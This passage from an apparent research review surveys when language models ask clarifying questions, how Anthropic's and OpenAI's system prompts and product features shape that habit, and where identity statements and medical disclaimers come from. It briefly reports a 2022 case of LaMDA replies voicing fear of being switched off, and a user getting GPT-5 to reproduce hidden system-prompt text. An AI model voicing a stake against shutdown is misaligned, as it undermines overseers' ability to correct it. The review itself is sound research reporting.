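| Fine-tuned to ask, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
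| Plus a reward model built on single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Plus double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn labels led to better questions in all three models. The single-turn reward model was an existing one trained on general chat data, though, so its unfamiliarity with trivia may explain part of the gap. The scores also rose on questions with only one answer, where there should be nothing to clarify. Zhang, Knox and Choi take this to mean that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general. The rise may also have come from hints given by the simulated users, who knew the right answer. The software discarded replies that contained the answer, but other replies could still have narrowed the possibilities.

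A second experiment let the models choose between asking and answering. Preference training with double-turn labels made all three models ask more often. Llama 2 went from asking for clarification on 12% of questions to 56%, Llama 3 from 40% to 57%, and Gemma from 43% to 61%. F1 rose by 3.0, 0.9 and 4.3 points, respectively.

The models were not much better than chance at choosing when to ask. Their choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% to 54.3% of the time, compared with 51.1% to 52.1% for asking equally often but at random. About 60% of the test questions were ambiguous, so a model that always asked would have matched about 60% of the time. Human judgements may be the wrong standard, since asking doesn't help if the model can't use the reply. On a measure that also considers whether the model's direct answer would have been correct, the models beat random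 choice by about four to seven points.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

One extra turn is enough for a trivia question, but a document or a program may take many. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward each reply for the conversation it leads to. During training, GPT-4o mini plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns, and the software scores the result:

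R = S − min(λT, 1) + J

S measures success at the task. T is the number of tokens, λ sets the penalty for length, and J is another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. The reward for a reply is the average R over several simulated continuations.

One example in the paper closely resembles the invented case of the ten labellers. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A provides code at once, but the code also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. Reply B first asks about the user's preferred word-splitting tool, error handling and installing the software package. A judge that rated only helpfulness preferred A. Both replies scored zero for immediate task success, because A's code was wrong and B had no code. Once the reward included simulated later turns, B scored much higher.

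Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way on coding conversations, then tested it on questions about short passages, some of them ambiguous. After training, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%, and on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. The paper describes its accuracy on clear questions as high, but the model asked for needless clarification nearly three times as often as before. If clear questions outnumbered ambiguous ones by four to one, about 32% of the trained model's requests for clarification would be needed, compared with 30% before training, so it had hardly improved at choosing when to ask.

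In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. It was also faster than the original model prompted to ask questions. One participant said the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over". However, every participant had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, so an extra turn was less of a burden to them than it would be to someone who wanted a quick answer.

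The simulated user is a weak point of this kind of training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of one small assistant on rewards for whole conversations, changing only the simulator, and 283 people compared the results. The copy trained with a model told to play a user did no better than the untrained assistant, winning 51% of comparisons. The copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%. Models told to play users tend to be too cooperative and too orderly. A simulated user who answers every question promptly and clearly would also make questions seem less of a burden on users than they are, although these win rates measure the assistants' overall quality and don't isolate the effect of their questions.

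Simulated users can also supply the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user rates each of the assistant's replies, and the assistant learns to raise its average rating across the conversation. Training on these ratings produced more satisfaction than training on an outside judge's ratings, and took less computation.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) have had the clearest success so far at teaching a model when to ask. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, they took complete requests from users of a commercial assistant and removed information in two steps. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications first became "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications", which hides the goal, and then "Help me work on this article", which hides the details too. Seven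 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a question in response to fewer than 11% of the requests at either step.

For training, a stronger model proposed several questions at each point in a conversation, and a simulated user answered them. Each question earned a reward for the missing facts it recovered immediately and for the quality of the final answers it tended to lead to. A question that recovered nothing lost points for wasting a turn. The team compared this method with a prompt that encouraged questions and with supervised fine-tuning on the best simulated conversations, all using Qwen3.5-27B:

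| Version | Asked when the goal was hidden | Asked when goal and details were hidden | Asked when the request was complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With a prompt to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Trained with rewards for each question | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made the model ask more questions, but it asked about complete requests as readily as about vague ones. Training made it better at judging when to ask. Most of that improvement came from fine-tuning on examples, and the elaborate rewards added only a little.

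Zhang, Bao and colleagues conclude that the model could already ask clarifying questions after pre-training and that something later suppressed this ability. The prompt shows that the finished model can ask, but they would need to test the base model to find out when it gained the ability and whether it ever asked more often. The trained model may also have learned to recognise this benchmark's style of vagueness. On ambiguous trivia questions from another collection, it asked only 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%. A version of Google's Gemma 3 trained in the same way reached 34.4%.

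### What developers say they want

Models may ask few clarifying questions partly by design. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guidelines for model behaviour, has moved towards answering first. The first draft, from May 2024, told the assistant to ask rather than guess when a user's request in a live conversation was significantly unclear. The 2025 versions tell the assistant to weigh the problems a wrong assumption could cause against the drawbacks of asking. The assistant should usually attempt the task, state its assumptions and make them easy for the user to correct. It should ask first when a wrong guess would cause too much trouble or the request is too unclear to attempt.

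By that standard, a good reply to the Rosberg question would be "Nico Rosberg's first Grand Prix was Bahrain in 2006. If you meant his father Keke, let me know." A test that sorts replies into questions and answers would probably count this as an answer, so a model that always replied this way could appear never to check what users meant.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic describes the character and conduct it wants from its models. It asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. It warns that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks that Claude does alone, and suggests finding a way to ask someone a question while continuing to work, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

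Both documents treat asking as a matter of judgement, and neither sets a target rate. Zhang, Bao and colleagues measured rates of up to 10.8% for GPT-5.4 and 8.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but these rates alone can't show how far either model falls short of its developer's aims. That would require checking whether the models stated their assumptions when they didn't ask, and how much harm their wrong guesses would have done.

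## What system prompts and product features do to clarifying questions

OpenAI's and Anthropic's public guidelines describe how a model should behave wherever people use it. A system prompt covers one product, and a developer can rewrite it in an afternoon without retraining the model. Anthropic publishes the main prompts for its Claude apps and keeps earlier versions online, so anyone can compare its instructions about clarifying questions across models. Anthropic changed those instructions several times in 2026.

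### Claude's instructions about questions

Claude Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April 2026 with a system prompt that covered clarifying questions in two places. Under an older rule for general conversation, Claude doesn't always ask questions, tries to avoid more than one per reply, and does its best with an ambiguous request before asking for clarification. In a separate section on when to act and when to clarify, Anthropic wrote that if only minor details are missing, people typically want "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". Claude should ask first only if it can't answer otherwise, for example because the user mentions a missing attachment. If a tool such as web search or the user's calendar could supply the missing detail, Claude should try it before asking.

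*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) lists this section among the additions for the new model. Under the two rules together, Claude should answer the Rosberg question with Nico's debut, or with both debuts, and only then check which driver the user meant.

Anthropic didn't keep the section for long. The June prompt for Claude Fable 5, a model in a tier above Opus, omits it but still has the limit of one question (Anthropic, *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5*, 2026). (Anthropic translates the titles of these pages but leaves the prompts in English.) The September prompt for Fable 5.1 drops the limit too (Anthropic, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). The prompts for Opus 5 keep the limit but also encourage Claude to converse by "asking specific and relevant questions" (Anthropic, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, 2026). By 9 November, Anthropic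 had also removed the April section from the prompt for Opus 4.7 itself (Anthropic, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7*, 2026).

| Prompt | At most one question per reply? | Other wording on when to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, 16 April | Yes | Attempt the task unless it is unanswerable; try tools before asking |
| Fable 5, 9 June | Yes | April section absent |
| Opus 5, 24 July | Yes | Ask specific and relevant questions in conversation |
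| Fable 5.1, 1 September | No | April section absent |
| Opus 5, 9 November | Yes | As in July, plus rules for children's medicines and for voting |
| Opus 4.7, 9 November | Yes | April section gone; look up personal details with tools; children's medicine rule |

All six versions tell Claude to address an ambiguous request before asking for clarification. The rule on children's medicines, which Anthropic added to the Opus 5 prompt between late July and the end of October, is an exception. It applies when someone says a medicine is for a child, unless they are a healthcare professional asking for work. If the person has given neither the child's age nor weight, Claude asks for both. It then looks for the product's label and reports the dose printed there. If it can't find the label, it doesn't give a dose from memory. A wrong guess could injure a child, so asking is much more important here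 than it is for a Formula One date. Taken literally, the rule doesn't require a question when a parent gives only the age, even though Anthropic notes in the same passage that the dose depends on weight.

Under the November prompt for Opus 5, if someone deciding how to vote hasn't mentioned their views or priorities, Claude first gives a short, neutral account of the choices and then asks what matters most to them. In a suspected mental health crisis, it should express its concern directly rather than ask questions meant to assess the person's safety. An average rate of asking across all kinds of conversation would hide these differences.

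By November, Anthropic's newer models Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were already available, so the wording for Opus 5 may not apply to them.

Anthropic states that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, so the changes also don't reach developers who call Claude from their own programs. Someone who used Opus 4.7 in the app in April and again in November was using a model with the same name but different instructions. If it had started asking more questions, the user might have concluded that Anthropic had retrained it.

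### Why an instruction is weak evidence of a cause

The limit of one question may not be the reason Claude asks few questions. Suppose that a model with no system prompt asked two or more questions in 40% of its replies to vague requests, and that adding the limit cut this to 5%. The limit would be restraining a trained habit. If the model did so in only 2% of its replies without the limit, the limit would merely reinforce what it already did. The medicine rule might create a habit, if the model would otherwise have given a dose straight away. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the model's behavior with and without the instruction, and a published prompt includes neither measurement.

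The history of a prompt offers clues about a model's habits. Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". It dropped this ban for Opus 4.7, presumably because the new model no longer overused them, Willison suggests. The ban was back in the first Opus 5 prompt in July and in the Fable 5.1 prompt in September. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls it a "hot fix", a quick patch for a habit that Anthropic had found hard to train out or had noticed too late. In November the ban was in the Opus 5 prompt but still not in the Opus 4.7 prompt, as one would expect of a correction for particular models.

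The medicine rule, by contrast, looks more like a policy for the whole product than a fix for one model's habits, because by November Anthropic had put the same text in the prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, two models of different generations. The limit of one question is harder to classify. Anthropic kept it for both Opus models but dropped it for Fable 5.1, perhaps because Fable 5.1 rarely asks several questions at once, or perhaps because Anthropic wanted to let it do so. Anthropic also removed the suggested numbers of searches from the web search rule in Fable 5.1's prompt. Breunig suggests that Claude may have been following those numbers too literally. Anthropic may have dropped the limit on questions for a similar reason.

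Instructions can also stay in a prompt after the model no longer needs them. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, for Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The deleted text may still have affected how often the models asked clarifying questions, which tests of the finished code might not detect.

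A restraining instruction may also be there to counter another instruction in the prompt, rather than something learned in training. The Opus 5 prompt encourages Claude to ask questions and show curiosity, and a few paragraphs later limits it to one question per reply. The limit could be there to contain that encouragement. If so, removing only the limit would make Claude ask more questions, while removing both instructions might change very little.

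An experiment that changes only the instruction avoids this guesswork. In one such experiment, Zhang, Bao and colleagues prompted Qwen3.5-27B to ask clarifying questions, and it asked far more often. Anthropic made a similar comparison for Opus 5, but with harmful requests instead of unclear ones. It reports that the model handled these requests better with the safety instructions in the app's prompt than through the API without a system prompt, in both single-turn and longer conversations. Prompts can therefore change what a model does, but neither comparison tested how the limit of one question affects Claude.

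A developer could start by testing the two public Opus 4.7 prompts, sending the model the same few hundred requests, some vague and some complete, under each prompt and under none. If the model asked clarifying questions more often under the later prompt, which lacks the April section, the next step would be to add back only that section, because Anthropic's other changes to the prompt could also explain the difference.

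### Closing offers

Closing offers best illustrate how a prompt can mislead, because developers have written instructions against them. In August 2025 a Reddit user claimed to have found the system prompt that ChatGPT used with GPT-5. TechBriefly reported that the text banned seven phrases, including "Would you like me to", "if you want, I can" and "shall I". It also allowed at most one necessary clarifying question, "at the start, not at the end", and told the model to take any obvious next step itself. OpenAI has not confirmed the text, and sceptical readers suggested it might be a decoy.

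The reported rule and Anthropic's differ on where a clarifying question should go. In response to the Rosberg question, ChatGPT could open with "Keke or Nico?" but should not ask this after giving Nico's debut, whereas Claude should give the debut first and then ask. Two assistants could therefore be equally good at recognising ambiguity and still score very differently on a test that counts only replies beginning with a question.

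If the text is genuine, it can't be the source of ChatGPT's closing offers, because it forbids them. The most likely source is training. A developer would have little reason to ban seven versions of the same offer unless the model kept making it, and Jung and colleagues found similar stock offers in several other models' replies. Because the prompt would suppress this tendency, a user who saw no offers in ChatGPT might wrongly conclude that GPT-5 didn't have it. Users who saw many offers might wrongly suspect that OpenAI had told the model to prolong the conversation.

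The evidence about OpenAI's newer models is better, because the company itself describes the behaviour that its suggested instructions are meant to correct. In OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, its current guidance for developers, it warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. It provides sample instructions for behaviours it has seen in the GPT-6.2 models. In one of these, the model must not stop after describing what it could do, offer to do the work, or give a partial answer unless it has no way to proceed. Another allows it to stop for clarification only in a few cases:

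- the scope of the task has changed significantly
- something concrete is blocking the work
- the user has a decision to make
- the next action is destructive or irreversible

Developers add these instructions themselves, so the habit was there before the instructions. OpenAI gives no figures for how common the habit is or how well the instructions work.

An offer is a worse problem when it replaces the work than when it follows it. A user who asks for a summary and gets one can ignore a last line like "Would you like this as a table?" But if the user asks an assistant to fix a program and comes back an hour later to "Shall I apply the fix?", they have lost the hour. Counting closing offers would not distinguish between these cases.

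In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic told Claude never to ask people to keep talking to it and to avoid repeating that it was willing to continue. It dropped these rules from the Fable 5.1 prompt. Breunig would like to see the data behind the deletion and guesses that the rules either made conversations end too abruptly or reduced how much people used Claude. Anthropic kept a narrower rule against trying to get another message out of a user who is ready to leave. It also added a line that lets Claude spread an answer over several turns and mention that it has more to add, which comes close to permitting a closing offer.

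A reply from Fable 5.1 shows how hard it is to tell whether a question comes from the model or the system prompt. The system prompt includes a sample exchange in which a parent wants a birthday banner with a running blue hedgehog, and Claude draws a skateboarding axolotl instead of the copyrighted character. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) tried the same request. Claude followed the sample almost word for word, then added a question that isn't in it, asking whether to "swap in his name or age" or change the colours to suit the party.

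The offer may have come from training, since Claude departed from the sample answer in its prompt to make it. The line about having more to add could also have encouraged a question at the end, as could a second sample in the prompt, about a picture-book cover, which ends by asking what title the user wants. A single reply isn't enough to identify the cause, but repeating the request many times with and without those two passages could be.

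### How deep research adds questions

ChatGPT's deep research feature is the clearest example of a product adding clarifying questions. The feature searches the web and other sources, often for tens of minutes, and returns a long report with citations. *Deep research*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes three steps in the ChatGPT version. First, an intermediate model such as GPT-4.1 asks the user about goals, preferences or constraints. Next, an intermediate model combines the request and the user's answers into a more detailed prompt. Finally, the research model starts work from that prompt.

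Developers who call the research models through the API get only the last step, the research itself. OpenAI says the model "will not ask for additional context or fill in missing information", so it expects a complete prompt and starts researching whatever it receives. Given "Write a report on Rosberg's career", ChatGPT could ask whether the user means Keke or Nico Rosberg. The research model called directly would have to pick one, and might spend half an hour researching the wrong driver.

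The four-way comparison would reveal this difference, but a tester could easily misinterpret it. Copying ChatGPT's system prompt into the API call would not restore the questions, because a separate model asks them before the research model runs. A tester who didn't know about that model might think that the research model asks questions in ChatGPT and that something about the API stops it. According to OpenAI, the research model doesn't ask them in either place.

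A language model still writes the questions, and GPT-4.1's training presumably affects their quality. The product adds a step in which a model's task is to ask them. Developers can add the same step to their own programs, and OpenAI provides examples, though it considers the step unnecessary when the original prompt is detailed enough.

Asking first makes sense here because a wrong guess can waste a long research run. Suppose a run takes 20 minutes, the user needs one minute to answer a question, and the answer always prevents a wrong guess. Asking takes one minute every time, while a wrong guess wastes 20, so asking saves time on average if the chance of a wrong guess is more than one in 20. For a quick chat reply, where a wrong guess might waste only 15 seconds, the same question would never save time. A company could therefore reasonably want its research feature to ask about requests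 that its ordinary chatbot should simply answer.

When a program calls the API, there may be nobody available to answer a clarifying question. OpenAI recommends running research requests in the background and having its servers notify the developer's program when a request finishes. If the program can't pass a question to a person, a model that stopped to ask one would return the question instead of a report.

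The feature has changed since OpenAI set out the three steps. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a help page from about mid-2026, describes a research plan that the user can edit before the search begins. ChatGPT still "may ask clarifying questions" alongside the plan, and the user can interrupt the research later to change its focus. The feature now runs on OpenAI's latest models by default. OpenAI doesn't mention an intermediate model on the page, so it's unclear whether a separate model still handles the clarifying step.

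An editable plan can partly replace a clarifying question. If the plan includes "Nico Rosberg's move from Williams to Mercedes", a user who meant Keke Rosberg can correct it before the research starts, without being asked. The plan in effect shows the assistant's assumptions, which OpenAI's Model Spec recommends stating. It also suits users who would struggle to answer an open question about their goals but can recognise a wrong plan.

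### Tools that ask, and tools that replace asking

Products can also give a model a tool for asking the user questions. OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6.2 describes one called request_user_input_async, which developers can add to their applications. The model sends a question through the tool and continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. A model building a website could ask which languages the site should support and write the login page in the meantime. In an ordinary chat, a question ends the model's turn and work stops until the user replies. The tool removes most of that delay, so more questions become worth asking even if the model is no better at choosing them. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic recommends the same approach for long tasks.

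Claude's chat app appears to have a question tool too. When Willison asked Claude to list its tools in April 2026, the list included one named ask_user_input_v0. Claude's own account is imperfect evidence, and it is hard to tell from the name when Claude uses the tool. Models normally receive a description of what each tool is for, but Anthropic does not include these descriptions in its published prompts. A description encouraging Claude to use its question tool could matter as much as the published limit of one question, and outsiders reading the published text wouldn't know about it.

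Other tools reduce the number of questions by finding the answer elsewhere. In the November prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells Claude to search for a suitable tool when someone mentions "my team" or "my location", rather than asking what they mean. If a user asks "did my team win last night", for example, Claude should find out which team they support and then get the score. Through the API with no such tools, the same model could only ask for the team's name or admit that it didn't know. A tester who saw a question through the API and none in the app might conclude that the app's prompt discourages questions. But the model could have noticed the missing information in both cases and asked only when it had no tool to find it.

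Developers and users can also change the habit with instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers of conversational products to define a "collaboration style", which includes when the assistant asks questions and when it makes assumptions. Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable* suggests that users with unresolved details tell Claude to interview them, one question at a time, about anything ambiguous. Anthropic told Opus 4.7 that users typically don't want such questions when only minor details are missing. This is compatible with the guide's suggestion, because the instruction to Opus 4.7 sets a default for everyone, while the interview is requested by a user who knows that the plan has gaps.

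### Text that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic publishes only some of the system prompt text its products use, which makes it harder to trace a habit to the model or the interface. Willison notes that it doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or for Claude Cowork, its tool for office work. For the chat app, it publishes only the core prompt. That prompt doesn't mention a tool for ending conversations, but when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about one, Claude described detailed rules for using it. Claude attributed the rules to extra blocks of text that the app adds for each enabled feature, such as memory, web search and file creation. Any of these blocks could contain instructions about clarifying questions. An outsider who adds the published prompt to an API call is therefore testing only part of the product's prompt, and the result may differ from the app's even if the model is identical.

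An API call without a system prompt can contain hidden text too. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer, 15 August 2025. The model could not have learned that day's date in training, so OpenAI must have supplied it. When Willison added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the same date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden text.

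Another user, Tommy Hughes, got GPT-5 to reproduce what may be the rest of that text. This part describes the model as an assistant accessed through an API and sets the default level of detail at 3, on a scale from 1 (the bare minimum) to 10 (as thorough as possible). Willison could not confirm the wording but thought it was probably accurate.

A setting like that could affect the habits a tester is trying to measure. A model set to 3 out of 10 might leave out a closing offer, or give Nico's debut without adding Keke's. If a tester found fewer closing offers through the API than in ChatGPT, the cause could be either a ChatGPT system prompt that encourages them or a hidden API setting that favors short answers.

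## Where "as an AI language model" comes from

A hidden system prompt can also include the model's name, so it could supply part of the best-known chatbot phrase, "As an AI language model, I...". If a user described a mole and asked, "Would you be worried?", a chatbot in the style of 2023 might reply, "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings, and I can't examine you. I'm not a doctor, so please see one."

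This reply makes three kinds of statement. "As an AI language model" identifies the assistant. "I don't have feelings" and "I can't examine you" describe its limits. "I'm not a doctor" is a professional disclaimer, which warns the user not to treat the answer as expert advice. An identity statement can be wrong, for example when a model names the wrong company as its maker. A stated limit can go out of date when the developer adds a tool, and a professional disclaimer can be true but useless.

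### How assistants learned the phrase

In June 2022 a Google engineer published conversations in which replies from LaMDA, the company's dialogue model, expressed a deep fear of being switched off. Google suspended him within days and dismissed him the next month, as Šekrst (2026) recounts in *Who Put the I in AI?*. That September DeepMind described Sparrow, a research chatbot trained partly on people's judgements of whether its replies broke a list of rules. The rules barred Sparrow from pretending to be human, claiming to have feelings or giving an impression of medical expertise. Together, these rules cover every part of the reply about the mole.

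OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months, people were pasting its replies into product reviews and academic papers without checking them, leaving in the stock phrase "as an AI language model". Later models could therefore have learned the phrase from the dialogues developers chose for post-training or from chatbot text on the web.

Šekrst counted how often "as an AI language model" appears in different training datasets. The Pile, a collection that predates most chatbot transcripts, has no instances in 383 billion tokens. Dolma, a newer collection, has about 730 in 2.6 trillion tokens. The example dialogues used to fine-tune OLMo 2, an open model, have roughly 1,740 in 0.65 billion tokens.

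To find out what a model learned from such text, Šekrst tested a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters at each stage of training. One test compared the probabilities of six possible next words after "As an AI language model, I don't have". In another, Šekrst raised questions about inner life in five ways, including directly and within a story about a chatbot, and counted the replies in which the model described itself as an AI in the first person.

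| Stage of training | Next word is "feelings" | Next word is "access" | Calls itself an AI, with chat template | Calls itself an AI, without template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 96.3% | Not applicable | 1.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 24.6% | 24.2% | 31.1% | 7.1% |
| After preference training | 23.1% | 20.5% | 33.5% | 5.5% |
| Released assistant | 21.3% | 24.7% | 33.8% | 5.2% |

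Šekrst expected the web text to teach the base model to deny having feelings, but the probability of "feelings" stayed close to zero through four trillion tokens. The base model favoured "access", probably because people often write that they don't have access to something. It could already write about chatbots that describe themselves, and 74% of first-person AI statements across the base versions tested came in continuations of the chatbot story. Supervised fine-tuning made this self-describing chatbot the default speaker.

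The last column shows how much this habit depends on the chat template. The model rarely called itself an AI when the same trained weights were given plain text without the template's turn markers. The habit is in the weights, but it mostly appears when the markers indicate an assistant's turn. The habit also depends on the task, even with the template. When Šekrst asked the released model to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with walks by a river or waking to birdsong.

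Preference training barely changed how often the model used the stock phrase, but it halved how often the model claimed consciousness in reply to direct questions, from 25.2% to 12.4%. Larger assistants go through much more post-training than this small model, so the percentages may not apply to them.

A trained denial is also poor evidence about whether a model has feelings. Šekrst compares such statements to a recording of someone saying it is raining, which is no evidence about today's weather. The people who compare replies for preference training can't observe a model's inner states, so they would reward the same denial whether it was true or false. Šekrst points out that the same objection applies to a trained claim to be conscious.

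### Models that give the wrong name

Post-training seems to teach models that they are AIs more reliably than it teaches them which AI they are. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that seven of the 27 models it tested misidentified themselves. It also collected earlier cases, including one in which Google's Gemini-Pro claimed in Chinese to be Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu.

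Some users take such a mistake as proof that a company has copied a rival's model. Li and colleagues compared the models' outputs and found that the models that made the mistake wrote quite differently from one another, so they attributed it to hallucination. The comparison is good evidence that the companies didn't simply rename someone else's model. But a company could train its own model partly on a rival's replies, a practice called distillation, and the model could pick up the rival's name without its general style.

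A model may also give a false name because the question suggests it. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked several models "Which version of Claude are you?" GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered that they were Claude 2.0. Since the question assumes that the model is Claude, the answers show how easily these models accepted a false identity, not what they would have called themselves if the question hadn't named Claude.

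Lehr and colleagues also tested the effect of a single identity line in the system prompt. They gave GPT-4o a list of good and bad words and had it put either its own name or a rival's next to each. A score of 1 means it always matched its own name with good words and the rival's with bad ones, and 0.5 means no preference.

| Condition | GPT against Claude | GPT against Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT website | 0.90 | 0.98 |
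| API, no identity line | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| API, told that it is ChatGPT | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| API, told that it is the rival | 0.004 | 0.002 |

One line in the prompt restored the preference seen on the website, and a false line reversed it, so the name that shaped this model's answers came largely from the prompt. This doesn't hold for every model, since Qwen-3 could name its maker without such a line.

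Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, made the test harder by hiding questions about identity inside puzzles, stories and images, with up to three follow-ups. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. It fell from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for Kimi-K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that developers strengthened identity training between versions, though they haven't confirmed this. Because the prompts were designed to confuse, these rates measure how reliably a model identifies itself under pressure and probably overstate everyday mistakes.

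Version numbers are even harder for a model to get right, since much of its training text predates its name. On a feedback forum for Kagi, a search company with its own chat assistant, a user called WhatMatters complained that Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified itself as Sonnet 3.5. Another participant reported a similar mistake through the API but not in Claude's web app, as you would expect if the app's system prompt supplied the right name. In the thread *Cursor indicates Sonnet 4.5 in output while Sonnet 4.6 is selected*, about a programming tool, the advice was to trust the model name on the screen over the model's own answer.

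### Names, limits and cautions in system prompts

Anthropic gives the model's name near the top of its app prompts. The November 2026 prompt for Opus 5 also covers two cases that training couldn't settle, because only the product has a record of them. A user may have switched models partway through a conversation, so an earlier message that gives another name may have been right. Or the user may have chosen a Fable model, and Anthropic's safety system may have redirected the request to Opus 5.

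A chatbot's habit of saying that it lacks access to something may come from training, but whether the statement is true depends on the interface. "I don't have access" is about seven times as common in OLMo 2's example dialogues as in Dolma, and a model that learns the phrase may keep using it after a developer connects the missing tool. In the April prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic told Claude to search for a suitable tool before saying that it lacked access to someone's location, calendar or files.

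In the same prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to remind people who want legal or financial advice that it is not a lawyer or financial adviser. The prompts for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 keep that rule and add that Claude is not a licensed psychiatrist and can't diagnose anyone. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic comes close to the old phrase when it writes that "as a language model in a chat interface" Claude can't verify what users say about a situation. Anthropic also asks for brief disclaimers in that prompt. A legal information program that calls the same model through the API would include the lawyer disclaimer only if training or the program's developer supplied it.

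Anthropic has also used the prompt to shape what Claude says about consciousness. In May 2025 it prompted the Claude 4 models to treat questions about their own consciousness and emotions as open, and not to claim definitively that they did or didn't have personal experiences. The April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 has no such line in its instructions on tone, wellbeing or contested topics. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which guides training, also calls for uncertainty on the subject, so the omission doesn't mean that the company wanted Claude to start giving firm answers. It may have decided that the line was no longer needed.

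### The fall in medical disclaimers

The best-known evidence that disclaimers have become rarer is about medicine. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, collected 500 medical questions and 1,500 images: 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin. Between February and April 2025 they used APIs to submit each item three times to models released from 2022 onwards. They counted statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" as disclaimers, but not advice to see a doctor.

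For the written questions, the average disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers. The 2022 figure is uncertain because it comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The decline also wasn't steady across companies. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, gave disclaimers 57.2% of the time.

The figures for images have a bigger problem. Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but also rates of 26.9%, 68.8% and 26.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the three types of image. Averaging their results for the four 2025 models gives about 10%. That would still be a large drop, but to about half the 2023 rate rather than nearly to zero.

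Because the researchers used APIs, changes to ChatGPT's system prompt or interface can't explain the results. They also tested old and new models in the same few weeks with the same questions. The clearest drop was in GPT-4o, whose May, August and November 2024 versions gave disclaimers for 11.7%, 1.7% and 0% of mammograms. A change in the weights is the most likely cause, though hidden text in the API calls could also have contributed. The results don't show how many warnings patients saw, since most patients use the apps.

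Models that read the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64). Developers may have relaxed the warnings as accuracy improved, or newer models may be both more accurate and less prone to stock phrases.

In a follow-up, *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patients' queries to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025. They also used APIs, with only "You are a helpful assistant" as the system prompt. Of the 908 replies, 97% advised seeing a medical professional, at least if symptoms got worse. This is compatible with the decline, because Sharma and colleagues excluded this kind of advice. Reis and colleagues recorded only the strongest warning in each reply, so "I'm not a doctor, but you should see one" counted as a referral. Models could therefore have almost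 stopped giving the disclaimer while still giving the referral.

Definitions don't explain every difference between studies. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays from children with cerebral palsy, counted explicit statements that the model couldn't give formal medical advice or a diagnosis. GPT-4o included one in 96.9% of its replies, far above its rates in the mammogram test. The model version, the wording of the request or the means of access could explain the gap.

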